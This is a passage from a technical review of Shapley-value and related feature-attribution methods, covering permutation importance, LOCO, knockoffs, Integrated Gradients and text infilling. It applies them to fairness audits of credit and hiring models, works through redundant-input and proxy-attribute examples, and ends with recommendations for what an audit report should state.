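The intervals also assume that the copula describes the data correctly. Gnasso proves an upper bound on the bias that arises when it doesn't. The bound grows with the square root of a standard measure of the mismatch between the true dependence and the closest Gaussian copula. More data does not remove this bias. In a simulation where two inputs were most strongly linked at low values, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent, the intervals for those inputs had coverage of 80% and 88%. Using too few orders may also have lowered coverage.

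A wrong model can also produce a false zero. In an earlier example, a fair coin flip determines whether X2 equals X1 or −X1, and a bank approves applicants with x1 above 1. X2 has about 20% of the explained-variance credit for the decision. But its correlation with X1 is zero, so a Gaussian copula would treat the two as independent and give X2 zero credit. With a large dataset, the interval would be narrow and the analyst would be confident in the wrong answer. More flexible copulas can reduce this risk, but they need more data.

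### Intervals for marginal values

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) develops confidence intervals for two common summaries of marginal Shapley values, the mean absolute value and the mean square. The values are those of the ideal prediction E[Y | X], so the intervals describe the population and not a particular bank's program. A fitted model only approximates the ideal prediction, and its errors would bias a simple average of its Shapley values. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main effect of these errors.

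For the mean absolute value, the corrections do not work at zero, where the absolute value function has a sharp corner. The method therefore replaces this function with a smooth curve that approximates it more closely as the dataset grows. The method also requires the altered rows of the marginal rule to be possible in the population, so it cannot be used on a file with both monthly and annual income.

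The difficulty at zero arises here too, because if the ideal prediction does not depend on an input, all of that input's marginal values are zero and the usual argument for the interval fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance so that the interval never becomes too narrow. In large samples, the interval then almost always contains a true zero, but the analyst has to choose the minimum, and a high one makes small non-zero values harder to detect.

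## The same choice in other attribution methods

Any attribution method that removes or changes an input to see what happens, including Shapley values, must choose a replacement for that input, and this choice largely determines which inputs get zero. But most other methods don't average over coalitions. Many change one input while all the others keep their real values, so they can give zero to a redundant input that a conditional Shapley value would credit.

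### Permutation importance

To measure permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one column so that each case gets another case's value, runs the model on the altered rows and records the rise in prediction error. This is the marginal rule applied to a single input. An unused input always gets zero, because shuffling it never changes the output.

The model may still use an input that scores zero, because the method measures changes in the model's error, not in its output. Suppose a bank's model gives weight to the application number, which is independent of repayment and of all the other inputs. Shuffling the numbers changes people's scores, but the shuffled column is no less informative than the original, so the average error stays the same. An auditor can avoid this false zero by measuring the average squared change in the score instead.

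Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for the ideal predictor, permutation importance is zero exactly when the input is redundant, under the noise assumptions of their minimal axiom and if no input is an exact function of the others. The ideal predictor ignores redundant inputs, so shuffling one has no effect even if it is correlated with the outcome. In the exclusive-or example, each coin is unrelated to the outcome, but shuffling it ruins the predictions. For the ideal predictor, then, some guides to these methods are wrong to state that permutation importance can only detect whether an input is unrelated to the outcome, on the grounds that shuffling breaks the input's links with everything else.

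Trained models can depart from this ideal. Ewald and colleagues simulated two nearly identical inputs that were irrelevant to the outcome, and their fitted linear model included the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. These terms almost cancel in the original data, but not when x1 alone is shuffled. If the inputs have variance 1, shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error by about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26. Ewald and colleagues blamed permutation importance for crediting useless inputs, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues blame the fitted model. For an auditor, the credit is accurate because the model does use both inputs.

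### Conditional permutation and LOCO

Conditional permutation replaces the input with a value drawn from its distribution given all the other inputs. One way to do this is to predict the input from the others and add a randomly chosen prediction error.

A redundant input gets zero under this method however the model uses it, because the value drawn to replace it has the same relationship to the outcome and the other inputs as the real value, so the average error cannot change. An unused input also gets zero, even if it would have helped predict the outcome. A zero therefore never proves that the model ignores the input, and it can prove that the input is redundant only if the model is close to the ideal predictor.

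In leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the analyst trains one model with the input and another without it, then compares their errors. No value takes the input's place, but the second model can recover the missing information from the remaining columns. A redundant input gets zero if the type of model is flexible enough to do this. A zero proves only that models of this type predict equally well without the input. Raskutti and colleagues show that it also proves redundancy if the models can represent the true probabilities and the error measure is lowest only when the whole predicted distribution is right, which excludes squared error because it depends only on the predicted average.

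With squared error and ideal predictors, conditional permutation gives exactly twice the LOCO value. LOCO compares the full model's prediction with the best prediction without the input, which is the average over the input's possible values. Conditional permutation compares two independent draws, and their difference has twice the variance of a single draw. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use this result to argue against treating the methods as incomparable merely because one of them retrains the model.

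The argument is more helpful to a scientist who uses models to study a population than to an auditor with one particular model. If a bank's model ignores debt, but debt helps to predict repayment, conditional permutation gives debt zero importance, while a LOCO analysis that trains two new models, one with debt and one without, gives it a positive value.

Conditional averaging alone is not enough to give credit to unused inputs. In the earlier Gaussian example, with f(x) = x1 and a correlation of 0.6, LOCO gives x1 a value of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and gives x2 zero. The explained-variance credits were 0.82 and 0.18, because Shapley values also include the variance x2 explains when x1 is missing.

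### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are a method for selecting inputs while limiting false discoveries. For each input, the analyst creates a synthetic counterpart, the knockoff, without using the outcome. Swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of inputs and knockoffs unchanged. The analyst then fits a model such as Lasso to the inputs and knockoffs together, and scores each input by the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

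A redundant input's score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative scores is an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. The analyst uses this estimate to set a threshold that keeps the expected share of redundant inputs among those selected below a chosen level, such as 10%.

This guarantee covers the list of selected inputs, not individual scores. A redundant input can get a non-zero score by chance, and an input that adds information can get a score of zero if there is too little data.

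### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, a method that researchers often use with neural networks, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves along a straight line to the real case x. It adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along the way:

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

An unused input gets an attribution of zero because the derivative with respect to it is zero everywhere. But a zero doesn't prove that an input is unused, since positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, f(x) = x(1 − x) rises and then falls by the same amount as x goes from 0 to 1, so the integral is zero.

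An input also gets zero whenever its value equals the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, even though the dark gaps on the left of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. Chen and colleagues give a similar example for baseline Shapley values, in which the baseline is the average person, so someone of average height and weight gets zero for both.

Saliency maps use only the derivative at the real case. Raskutti and colleagues compared them with Integrated Gradients on ten images of the digit 0. For the images the network classified most confidently, the saliency maps were almost blank, because the output had levelled off and small changes to the image no longer affected it. Integrated Gradients still highlighted pixels, because the output had changed earlier on the path.

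### Two exact copies

The methods differ most when one input is an exact copy of another. Let X2 = X1, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the outcome also equal X1. One program returns x1 and another returns the average of x1 and x2, so both predict perfectly. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for permutation, conditional permutation and LOCO. It also gives the knockoff score and, for Integrated Gradients, the attribution at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0).

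| Method | x1, if the program returns x1 | x2, if the program returns x1 | Each copy, if the program averages them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knockoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The knockoff scores are zero because x1 and x2 are equal, and swapping x1 with its knockoff must preserve that equality. The knockoff of x1 must therefore equal x2, which makes it identical to x1, and a fair comparison cannot favour one of two identical columns.

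Both LOCO scores of zero are correct, because either column can replace the other. But dropping both columns raises the squared error from 0 to 1, the full variance of the outcome. An auditor who takes a zero to mean that the model does not rely on a column would dismiss both columns, and with them the only information the model uses. Dropping the copies as a group avoids this mistake if the auditor knows they are copies.

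Permutation credits whichever copy the program reads, but it understates information that the program spreads over many columns. If a program averages ten copies, shuffling one raises the error by only 2/10² = 0.02, which is 1% of the value a copy gets when it is the only one the program reads.

### Simulations with redundant inputs

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested these methods in the ten-input simulation described earlier, in which neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome is X0 + 2X1 − X4² + X7X8. Permutation, conditional permutation and LOCO all gave values near zero to the unneeded input that the researchers highlight. Conditional permutation and LOCO also gave an important input similar values after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

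A test on bicycle-hire data was harder to interpret. The researchers argue that the year is unimportant because every method that satisfies their axiom gave it a value near zero, but they acknowledge that these methods could all be wrong. They therefore added an artificial input with no information of its own and a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real inputs. Permutation importance gave this input a value of zero because the trained models did not use it. Its LOCO values varied widely and were often non-zero because two separately trained models can differ in accuracy by chance.

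In other simulations with correlations of 0.9, redundant inputs sometimes had a small positive permutation importance in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. These scores may describe the models accurately, since the models had not fully learned to ignore those inputs.

Raskutti and colleagues compared more methods on their ten simulated datasets, each with 18 inputs, 12 of them pure noise. In the dataset of redundant pairs described earlier, permutation importance and Integrated Gradients credited both members of all three pairs. LOCO gave all six inputs scores about as small as the estimation errors for the noise inputs. Knockoffs credited some of the copies, but less than permutation did.

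In another dataset, the formula used only one member of each pair. Simple correlation with the outcome still gave the unused members credit, while knockoffs pushed their scores towards zero, more reliably with more data. LOCO also missed inputs that mattered only in combination, because the retrained models had not learned the interactions. A LOCO value near zero can therefore result from poor training as well as redundancy.

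The disagreement also appears in real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of breast tumour in 461 patients, using 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs gave no evidence that the protein added information beyond the other measurements. Conversely, knockoffs gave high importance to one microRNA, although the forest's average prediction hardly varied with its level.

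### Blank patches and missing words

Covering part of an image with a black square uses a fixed baseline, as does deleting a word from a sentence or replacing it with an unknown-word marker. Filling the gap with a generative model approximates the conditional rule, because the model generates content that fits the surroundings.

Kim and colleagues proposed this kind of infilling for text classifiers in 2020. Their method hides one word, uses the language model BERT to predict likely replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The word's credit is the difference between this average and the original output, on a log-odds scale.

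BERT often restores the original word, which can hide how much the classifier relies on it. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examines a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 98%. Suppose the classifier's probability of a positive review is 0.9 with that word and 0.1 with any other. The average over BERT's replacements is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, only 0.016 below the original, although changing the word lowers the probability by 0.8.

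Pham and colleagues confirmed that such words got almost no credit, both before and after they randomised the classifier's weights. They conclude that infilling would be unfaithful to the classifier even with a perfect language model. The near-zero credit correctly shows that the word adds little to the rest of the sentence. But it doesn't show whether the classifier reads the word, for the same reason that conditional permutation doesn't show whether a program reads a copied column. A conditional Shapley value could still credit both "stepping" and "stone", because it also includes coalitions in which both are missing.

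Tests of these methods can also depend on how words are removed. A common test removes the most highly rated words and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. On film reviews, the attribution method that removed words the same way as the test scored better. When the test deleted words, deletion scored 0.424 and infilling 0.473, where lower is better. When the test replaced words using BERT, infilling scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507.

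Pham and colleagues therefore also retrained classifiers after removing the highest-rated words, where a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution. Infilling was never significantly better than deletion. When they removed the top 10% of words, accuracy fell to 74.6% using attributions from deletion and 76.2% using those from infilling. Attributions from deletion also agreed better with the words people highlighted as important.

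Infilling did consistently improve LIME's results in the retraining tests, though not its agreement with human highlights. LIME removes about half of the words at a time, which often leaves ungrammatical fragments. Realistic replacements may matter more when much of the sentence is missing.

The same reasoning applies to images. If an infilling model replaces a patch of sky with nearly identical sky, the output hardly changes and the patch gets little credit, even if the classifier depends on sky to recognise aeroplanes. Pham and colleagues note that earlier image infillers produced either unnatural pictures or only one plausible replacement per image. A single replacement is one draw from the conditional distribution, so it can differ considerably from the conditional average.

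### Passages that repeat each other

Many systems answer questions by retrieving passages and adding them to a language model's prompt. Deleting a passage is a fairly realistic change, since these systems can work with different numbers of them. But retrieved passages often repeat each other.

Suppose two passages contain the same fact, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if it sees at least one of them and 0.1 if it sees neither. Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so scoring passages by deleting them one at a time gives each zero. The Shapley value, with deletion as the removal rule, gives each passage (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values this way, by supplying different subsets of the documents and measuring the probability of the original answer. It avoids a marginal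 step in KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, because overlapping documents violate that step's independence assumption.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures how repetition affects methods that mask evidence in long visual documents. One method masks each element of a page, finds the one whose removal lowers the answer's probability the most, and discards ambiguous questions. It kept 68% of 115 questions whose evidence appeared only once, but 37% of 30 questions whose evidence had a copy. Because the second group is small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%, but the gap is in the expected direction. A related method withholds an answer if masking the cited region leaves the answer unchanged, so it can reject a correct citation because the fact also appears elsewhere.

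*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds near-duplicate passages to prompts and calculates a "duplicate split score", which is lower when credit stays on one copy instead of spreading across several. Explanations with low scores are shorter but not always more accurate, because if the model would give the same answer from either copy, choosing one is arbitrary.

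The model's memory can act as another copy of a retrieved passage, and deleting the passage does not remove that copy. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) notes that when a retrieved passage overlaps with the training data, a model can produce matching text entirely from memory. An answer that agrees with a passage therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on it. The paper compares the model's internal activity with and without the passage and finds a signal of earlier exposure that is not visible in the output. This signal cannot establish which source the model used for a particular answer.

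### A vehicle reading road signs

The choice also arises for agents that learn by trial and error. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a vehicle that follows the arrows on road signs. Its route has two signs, one pointing right and marked 10 miles, the other pointing left and marked 2 miles. The vehicle turns right at the first sign, while its average probability of turning right over the two junctions is ½.

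The conditional rule gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each, because a distance of 10 miles reveals that the arrow points right. If the vehicle reads only arrows, the marginal rule gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance zero. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional rule because the marginal one creates signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles. They also consider retraining the agent without the missing input, but it might then learn different behaviour. Another option is to replace the missing input with a special value for "unknown", but the agent has never learned what that value means.

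## Auditing which inputs a deployed model relies on

An auditor who asks whether a bank's model relies on ethnicity could mean any of four things:

1. Does the program read the ethnicity column?
2. Do the program's outputs carry information about ethnicity, perhaps through proxies?
3. Would its predictions get worse without the column?
4. Would the bank have decided differently if the applicant's ethnicity had been different?

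The answer to one question can be yes while the answers to the others are no, and each needs its own measurement.

| Question | Measurement | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program read the column? | Change the column alone and rerun the program, or compute marginal Shapley values | Access to the program |
| Do the outputs carry information about the attribute? | Compare the outputs of different groups | The outputs and each person's attribute |
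| Would performance fall without the column? | Retrain without it and compare the errors (LOCO) | Training data with outcomes |
| Would the decision change if the attribute changed? | Work out what the person's other inputs would have been, then rerun the program | The program and a causal model |

The first question doesn't require Shapley values. If changing the column alone changes any output, the program reads it. An auditor who has only a log of inputs and outputs can test whether the outputs still depend on the attribute once the other inputs are known. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes a test of this kind for rankings. The test removes the parts of the ranking and the attribute that the observed inputs predict, then measures the association between what remains of each.

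The second question applies even to attributes that the program never receives. The auditor needs to know each person's group, and the groups must be large enough to compare. A common rule of thumb flags a group if its approval rate is below four-fifths of another group's. If both groups have a true approval rate of 50%, but one has 20 applicants and the other has many thousands, the rule will flag the small group by chance about 13% of the time. If the smaller group instead has 2,000 applicants and an approval rate of 45%, compared with 50% in the larger group, the rule won't flag it, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* therefore recommends using hypothesis tests that adapt to group size and reporting the smallest disparity that the data could reveal.

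### Two models with the same conditional shares

Let P be a postcode score and A a protected attribute measured on a scale, such as age. Both are standard Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.6. One bank scores applicants with f = P, and another uses g = P − 0.6A, which subtracts the part of P that A predicts.

| Measurement | f = P | g = P − 0.6A |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional share of explained variance: P | 0.82 | 0.82 |
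| Conditional share of explained variance: A | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Marginal value of P | P | P |
| Marginal value of A | 0 | −0.6A |
| Correlation of the output with A | 0.6 | 0 |

People with a high A tend to get high scores from the first model, even though it never reads A. The second model reads A, but its scores are independent of A because g and A are jointly Gaussian and their covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

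The conditional shares are identical because each one averages what an input explains on its own and what it adds once the other input is known. In f, as in the earlier example with f(x) = x1, A is redundant: it explains 36% of the output's variance on its own and nothing more once P is known. In g, A is a suppressor, which explains nothing on its own but adds 36% once P is known, so the average is again 18%. A chart of average absolute values would not distinguish the models either, because its two bars have the same relative lengths in both cases.

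Marginal Shapley values show which model uses A, and comparing the outputs directly with A shows which model's scores carry information about it. Neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values show both. An auditor who has already computed conditional values can learn more by looking at A's contribution to each coalition separately. Its contribution to the empty coalition is the share of variance that A explains on its own, which is 36% for f and zero for g.

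The answer to the third question depends on the outcome as well as the model. If the outcome is P plus independent noise, f is the ideal predictor and adding A would not improve it. The mean squared error of g is 0.36 higher than that of f, so the second bank would make better predictions if it dropped A and retrained. If the outcome is instead P − 0.6A plus noise, dropping A and retraining would raise that bank's mean squared error by 0.23.

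### Dividing a gap among the inputs

Some methods use Shapley values to explain a difference between groups. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) treats the groups themselves, such as men and women, as the players. It tests whether a fairness criterion holds and attributes any disparity to specific inputs. A simpler method is to compare the average Shapley value of each input between groups. The table shows how much each part of the score changes, on average, from one person to another whose A is higher by 1:

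| Model | Rule | Part from P | Part from A | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = P | Marginal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| f = P | Conditional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| g = P − 0.6A | Marginal | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| g = P − 0.6A | Conditional | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0 |

The totals are the same under both rules because the Shapley values must add up to the output. The auditor could find the totals without Shapley values by comparing the scores, so the attributions add only how each total is divided among the inputs.

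Under the marginal rule, the postcode score accounts for the whole gap in f, and the two parts cancel in g. The conditional rule assigns half of the gap in f to an attribute that the program never reads. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can divide credit between protected attributes and their proxies in a way that is technically correct but misleading about the source of discrimination. As with duplicate columns, the marginal rule divides credit this way only if the program reads both the protected attribute and its proxy.

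### Changing the person instead of the column

Setting input A to a new value in the program does not show what would have happened if the person had been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) examines whether a man with a 60% chance of getting a loan would have had the same chance if he had been a woman. Changing only the gender column does not answer this, because gender influences other inputs, directly and indirectly.

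Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017 as a criterion for this question. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes how an auditor starts with a causal model, changes the protected attribute, recalculates the other inputs and compares the outputs. The auditor can then count how many rejected people the deployed model would have approved, and how many approved people it would have rejected.

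The causal model is necessary because different causal stories can fit the same data. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use three effects to describe a difference between groups:

- The direct effect is what happens if the attribute changes and the other inputs stay as they were.
- The indirect effect is what happens if the program still receives the old attribute, but the other inputs take the values that the new attribute would have given them.
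- The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between the groups if everyone had the same value of the attribute.

Suppose first that A influences P, perhaps because it affects where people can afford to live. Then suppose that a common cause, such as birthplace, produces the whole correlation. When A rises by 1, the effects on the average score are:

| Source of the correlation | Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
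|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A influences P | f | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A influences P | g | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause | f | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Common cause | g | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing a person's A produces the direct and indirect effects but not the spurious one. If A influences P, the change raises the score under f by 0.6 and does not affect the score under g. If A and P are related only through a common cause, the change does not affect the score under f and lowers the score under g by 0.6. The auditor cannot tell which case holds from data on P, A and the two outputs. The program alone is enough to find only the direct effect, which matches the marginal values of A in these linear models.

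Rho and colleagues' formal definition of the counterfactual uses a person's actual attributes to learn about her, then changes her race and allows the attributes that depend on race to change too. Their introduction to the question describes changing her race while "holding all the other attributes unchanged", which captures only the direct effect.

Even a correct causal diagram may not show whether changing an input would change decisions. Suppose A and P are independent fair coins, the program returns P, and the diagram allows A to influence P. The same data could arise in two ways. A may have no influence on P, in which case changing A would change nobody's decision. Or P may be the exclusive-or of A and a hidden fair coin, in which case changing A would reverse everybody's decision.

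Rho and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the causal diagrams that are compatible with the data.
2. Discard those that contradict what experts know about the subject.
3. For each remaining diagram, sample many hidden mechanisms that fit the data, and calculate the effect under each one.
4. Combine the results into an interval.

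When the method was applied to COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants, changing race from the other groups to African-American had a positive spurious effect on the score, and moving from young to old had a negative direct effect. The method works with categorical data and does not assume linear relationships, but when causal knowledge is weak, its interval for an effect may be too wide to settle an individual complaint.

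A similar calculation works for the postcode models. If A influences P with strength b, and a common cause accounts for the rest of the correlation, raising A by 1 changes f by b and g by b − 0.6. An auditor who assumes that b lies between 0 and 0.6 can conclude that the change is between 0 and 0.6 for f, and between −0.6 and 0 for g.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a narrower test that doesn't need the causal model. The test neutralises the protected proxies in a candidate's record, reruns the hiring program and checks whether the decision changes. An auditor only needs to be able to query the program to find out whether its use of those proxies affected that decision, but someone still has to choose the proxies. If the auditor neutralises P in f, every applicant gets the same score, including those for whom P was a sound predictor of repayment.

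### Zero credit does not establish equal outcomes

One shortcut is to include the protected attribute as a player and treat a Shapley value of zero for everyone as proof that the outputs don't depend on it. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that this works for linear models whose inputs are all independent. In such a model, an input that varies has a Shapley value of zero for everyone only if its coefficient is zero, which makes the output independent of that input.

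In one counterexample with dependent inputs, the marginal and conditional Shapley values of a protected attribute are both zero even though the model's output determines that attribute. Let X1 be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the protected attribute be Z = X1², and let the model be f = x1. The marginal value of Z is zero because the model does not use Z. The conditional value is half the average of X1 given Z, which is zero because, for each value of Z, X1 is equally likely to be the positive or the negative square root.

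The output still depends on Z. It is 1 or −1 for people with Z = 1, and 2 or −2 for people with Z = 4. If the bank approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first. The auditor would also miss this difference by comparing average scores, so it is important to compare the whole distributions and the resulting decisions.

### Comparing explanations between groups

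Mougan and colleagues propose testing the Shapley values of all the inputs together. A model satisfies their criterion of "equal treatment" if the joint distribution of its Shapley values is the same in every protected group. The outputs then also have the same distribution in every group, because each person's output is the overall average output plus the sum of that person's Shapley values.

Testing each input separately can miss a difference in the model's outputs between groups. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coins, let f = x1 − x2, and let the protected group consist of people whose two coins match. Each input's marginal Shapley value has the same distribution in both groups, but the output is zero for everyone in the protected group and nonzero for everyone else.

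Conversely, a model can have equal outcomes and fail the equal-treatment test. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, everyone has a low number, drawn uniformly from −3 to −1, and a high number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2. In one group x1 is the high number and x2 is the low one, and in the other group they are reversed. The model adds the two, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups. With the whole population as the reference, the marginal Shapley value of x1 averages 2 in the first group and −2 in the second. Mougan and colleagues instead subtract each group's own average, so the values differ between groups only in the shape of their distributions.

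The name "equal treatment" is questionable here, because the program applies the same formula to everyone. If one group did better in exams and the other in coursework, a program that simply added the two marks would fail the test. In a linear model, marginal values are rescaled inputs, so the criterion requires the inputs with non-zero coefficients to be jointly independent of the protected group. Both postcode models fail, even though g's scores are independent of A.

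To test the criterion, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the "inspector", to predict each person's group from that person's Shapley values, leaving out the Shapley value of the protected attribute. They test the inspector on new cases and measure its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. If the groups have identical explanations, the AUC is 0.5.

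*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) applied the test to US census data. The AUC was 0.501 for randomly assigned groups (95% interval 0.494 to 0.507). It ranged from 0.598 to 0.795 for pairs of racial groups, clearly above chance in every case.

These figures measure how well explanations identify a person's group, not how much the group affects her score. Suppose the model is x1 + 0.001P, where X1 is independent of P and A, and the two groups have values of A above and below average. An inspector that can rescale its inputs freely will reach an AUC of about 0.78 from the postcode's tiny Shapley values, just as it would for f = P, while the model's scores give an AUC of 0.500. The inspector's coefficients can mislead in the same way, because Mougan Navarro's formula for a linear inspector implies that halving an input's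 weight in the model doubles the inspector's coefficient for it.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* compares marginal and conditional Shapley values in this test. For linear models on four census tasks, the inspector's AUC differed between the two by about one part in a million. For one task, the inspector's coefficients agreed to within 0.00002, apart from one reversed sign. Such close agreement suggests that the two sets of Shapley values were almost identical, which would be surprising for correlated inputs such as age, education and marital status. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the choice between them is unimportant in this test.

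### Fairness criteria and kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues describe common fairness criteria as different ways for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. The table gives their interpretation of each criterion and applies it to the two postcode models. The equalized odds result is for the case where the outcome is exactly P.

| Criterion | What must be true | f = P | g = P − 0.6A |
|---|---|---|---|
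| Demographic parity | The output is independent of A | Fails | Passes |
| Equalized odds | The output is independent of A given the true outcome | Passes | Fails |
| Individual fairness | A small change in A alone leaves the output unchanged | Passes | Fails |
| Counterfactual fairness, if A influences P | Intervening on A leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged | Fails | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness, if there is only a common cause | Intervening on A leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged | Passes | Fails |

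In the terms used earlier, demographic parity requires A to be unrelated to the output. Equalized odds requires A to add no information about the output once the true outcome is known. Equality of opportunity requires this only among people with a good outcome, such as those who would repay. Individual fairness requires A to be unused near the case in question, and counterfactual fairness requires A to have no causal effect on the output. Proxy fairness, the conditional null described earlier, is a condition on an input, not on the model. P fails it because P is correlated with A and there are no other inputs to make P redundant.

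Two of these translations are narrower than the original criteria. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people, including people who differ in an input other than A. An auditor also needs a measure of similarity, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes as hard to obtain. The translation of counterfactual fairness compares distributions, but the original criterion applies to each person. In the hidden coin example, intervening on A would reverse every individual decision without changing the distribution.

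Neither postcode model passes all the tests, so "the model is fair" would be an incomplete finding for either bank. Choosing a criterion is a policy decision, but once someone has chosen one, the table shows which quantity the auditor should measure.

### Auditing several trained models

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem about unstable rankings to fairness audits. Suppose an auditor decides that a model relies on a proxy if the proxy ranks above some harmless input, such as postcode above income bracket. Their fairness-audit theorem shows that if the two inputs are strongly correlated and have similar importance on average across retrained models, an audit of one model will flag the proxy about half the time. Audits of two separately trained models would then give different results about half the time.

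The proof relies on the earlier symmetry argument, so it requires that neither the population nor the training method favour one input over the other. It also requires training to be random and ties to have probability zero. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about ties is informal.

These assumptions give a probability of one half when the two inputs are equally important on average. The theorem only requires "similar" importance, which is a looser condition, and the conclusion does not follow from it. For an audit of one model at the usual 5% significance level, the condition allows an average gap in importance of up to 1.96 times the gap's standard deviation across models. If the average gap is one standard deviation and the gap is roughly normally distributed, the input that is more important on average will come first in 84% of models, and two audits will disagree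 27% of the time. Near the limit, the same input will come first in about 97% of models.

Correlation alone is a poor guide to the size of the problem. In a credit example from Caraker and colleagues, the main reason for rejection changed between models in 20% of cases at a correlation of 0.3, in none at correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, and in 28% at 0.9. They also calculate that an audit of three protected attributes, each with an unstable proxy, would get all three rankings right only one time in eight if the three errors are independent.

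Caraker and colleagues conclude that such an audit depends on the random seed rather than on the model's reliance on the attribute. But retrained models can differ in what they rely on, so two audits with opposite findings may both be right about the models they examined. Comparing a proxy with a harmless input is also a weak test, because a model can rely heavily on the proxy even if it ranks second.

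The paper recommends training at least five models when important inputs are correlated. For each correlated pair, the auditor divides the average difference in importance by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the paper recommends DASH, its averaging method. It also suggests disclosing which correlated inputs have an unstable importance ranking and how often it changes.

A ranking can pass the five-model test and still be unreliable. Caraker and colleagues write that pairs above the threshold change order in at most about 2.5% of cases, but their formula gives about 19% for a pair that barely passes with five models. Elsewhere they describe the test as a fast screen with limited power.

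An auditor can still train several models to learn whether a bank model's use of postcode is typical of its training method or an accident of one run. This may also reveal an equally accurate model that uses postcode less. These results and the findings about the deployed model belong in separate parts of the audit report.

### What an audit report should state

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a Shapley value in an audit report:

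- The value function, with the software setting that selects it. For f = P, the protected attribute gets zero under the marginal rule and 18% of the explained-variance credit under the conditional rule.
- The list of players. If the auditor leaves A off the list for f, the conditional share of P rises from 82% to 100%.
- The reference data. Under g, an applicant with A = 1 gets a marginal value of −0.6 for that attribute if the reference is the whole population. If the auditor compares her only with people whose A averages 1, she gets zero.
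- The estimator, including the number of cases, coalitions or orders, and fillers. Exact matching on unique values, for example, would give P and A equal credit under both models.
- The uncertainty. An interval for the deployed program should be separate from the variation between retrained models. For a credit close to zero, the report should give the upper end of the interval.

The auditor should also state in the report which of the four questions each number is used to answer. Alongside the attributions, the report should include the result of changing only the protected column, a comparison of outputs between groups with the size of each group, and any loss of accuracy from retraining without that column. If the auditor makes a claim about what would have happened to a different person, they should state the causal assumptions next to it.

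Finally, the report needs the version of the program and the date of the data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes credit-scoring models in which explanations went out of date more often for minority groups. An applicant who followed the advice in an outdated explanation could still be rejected.
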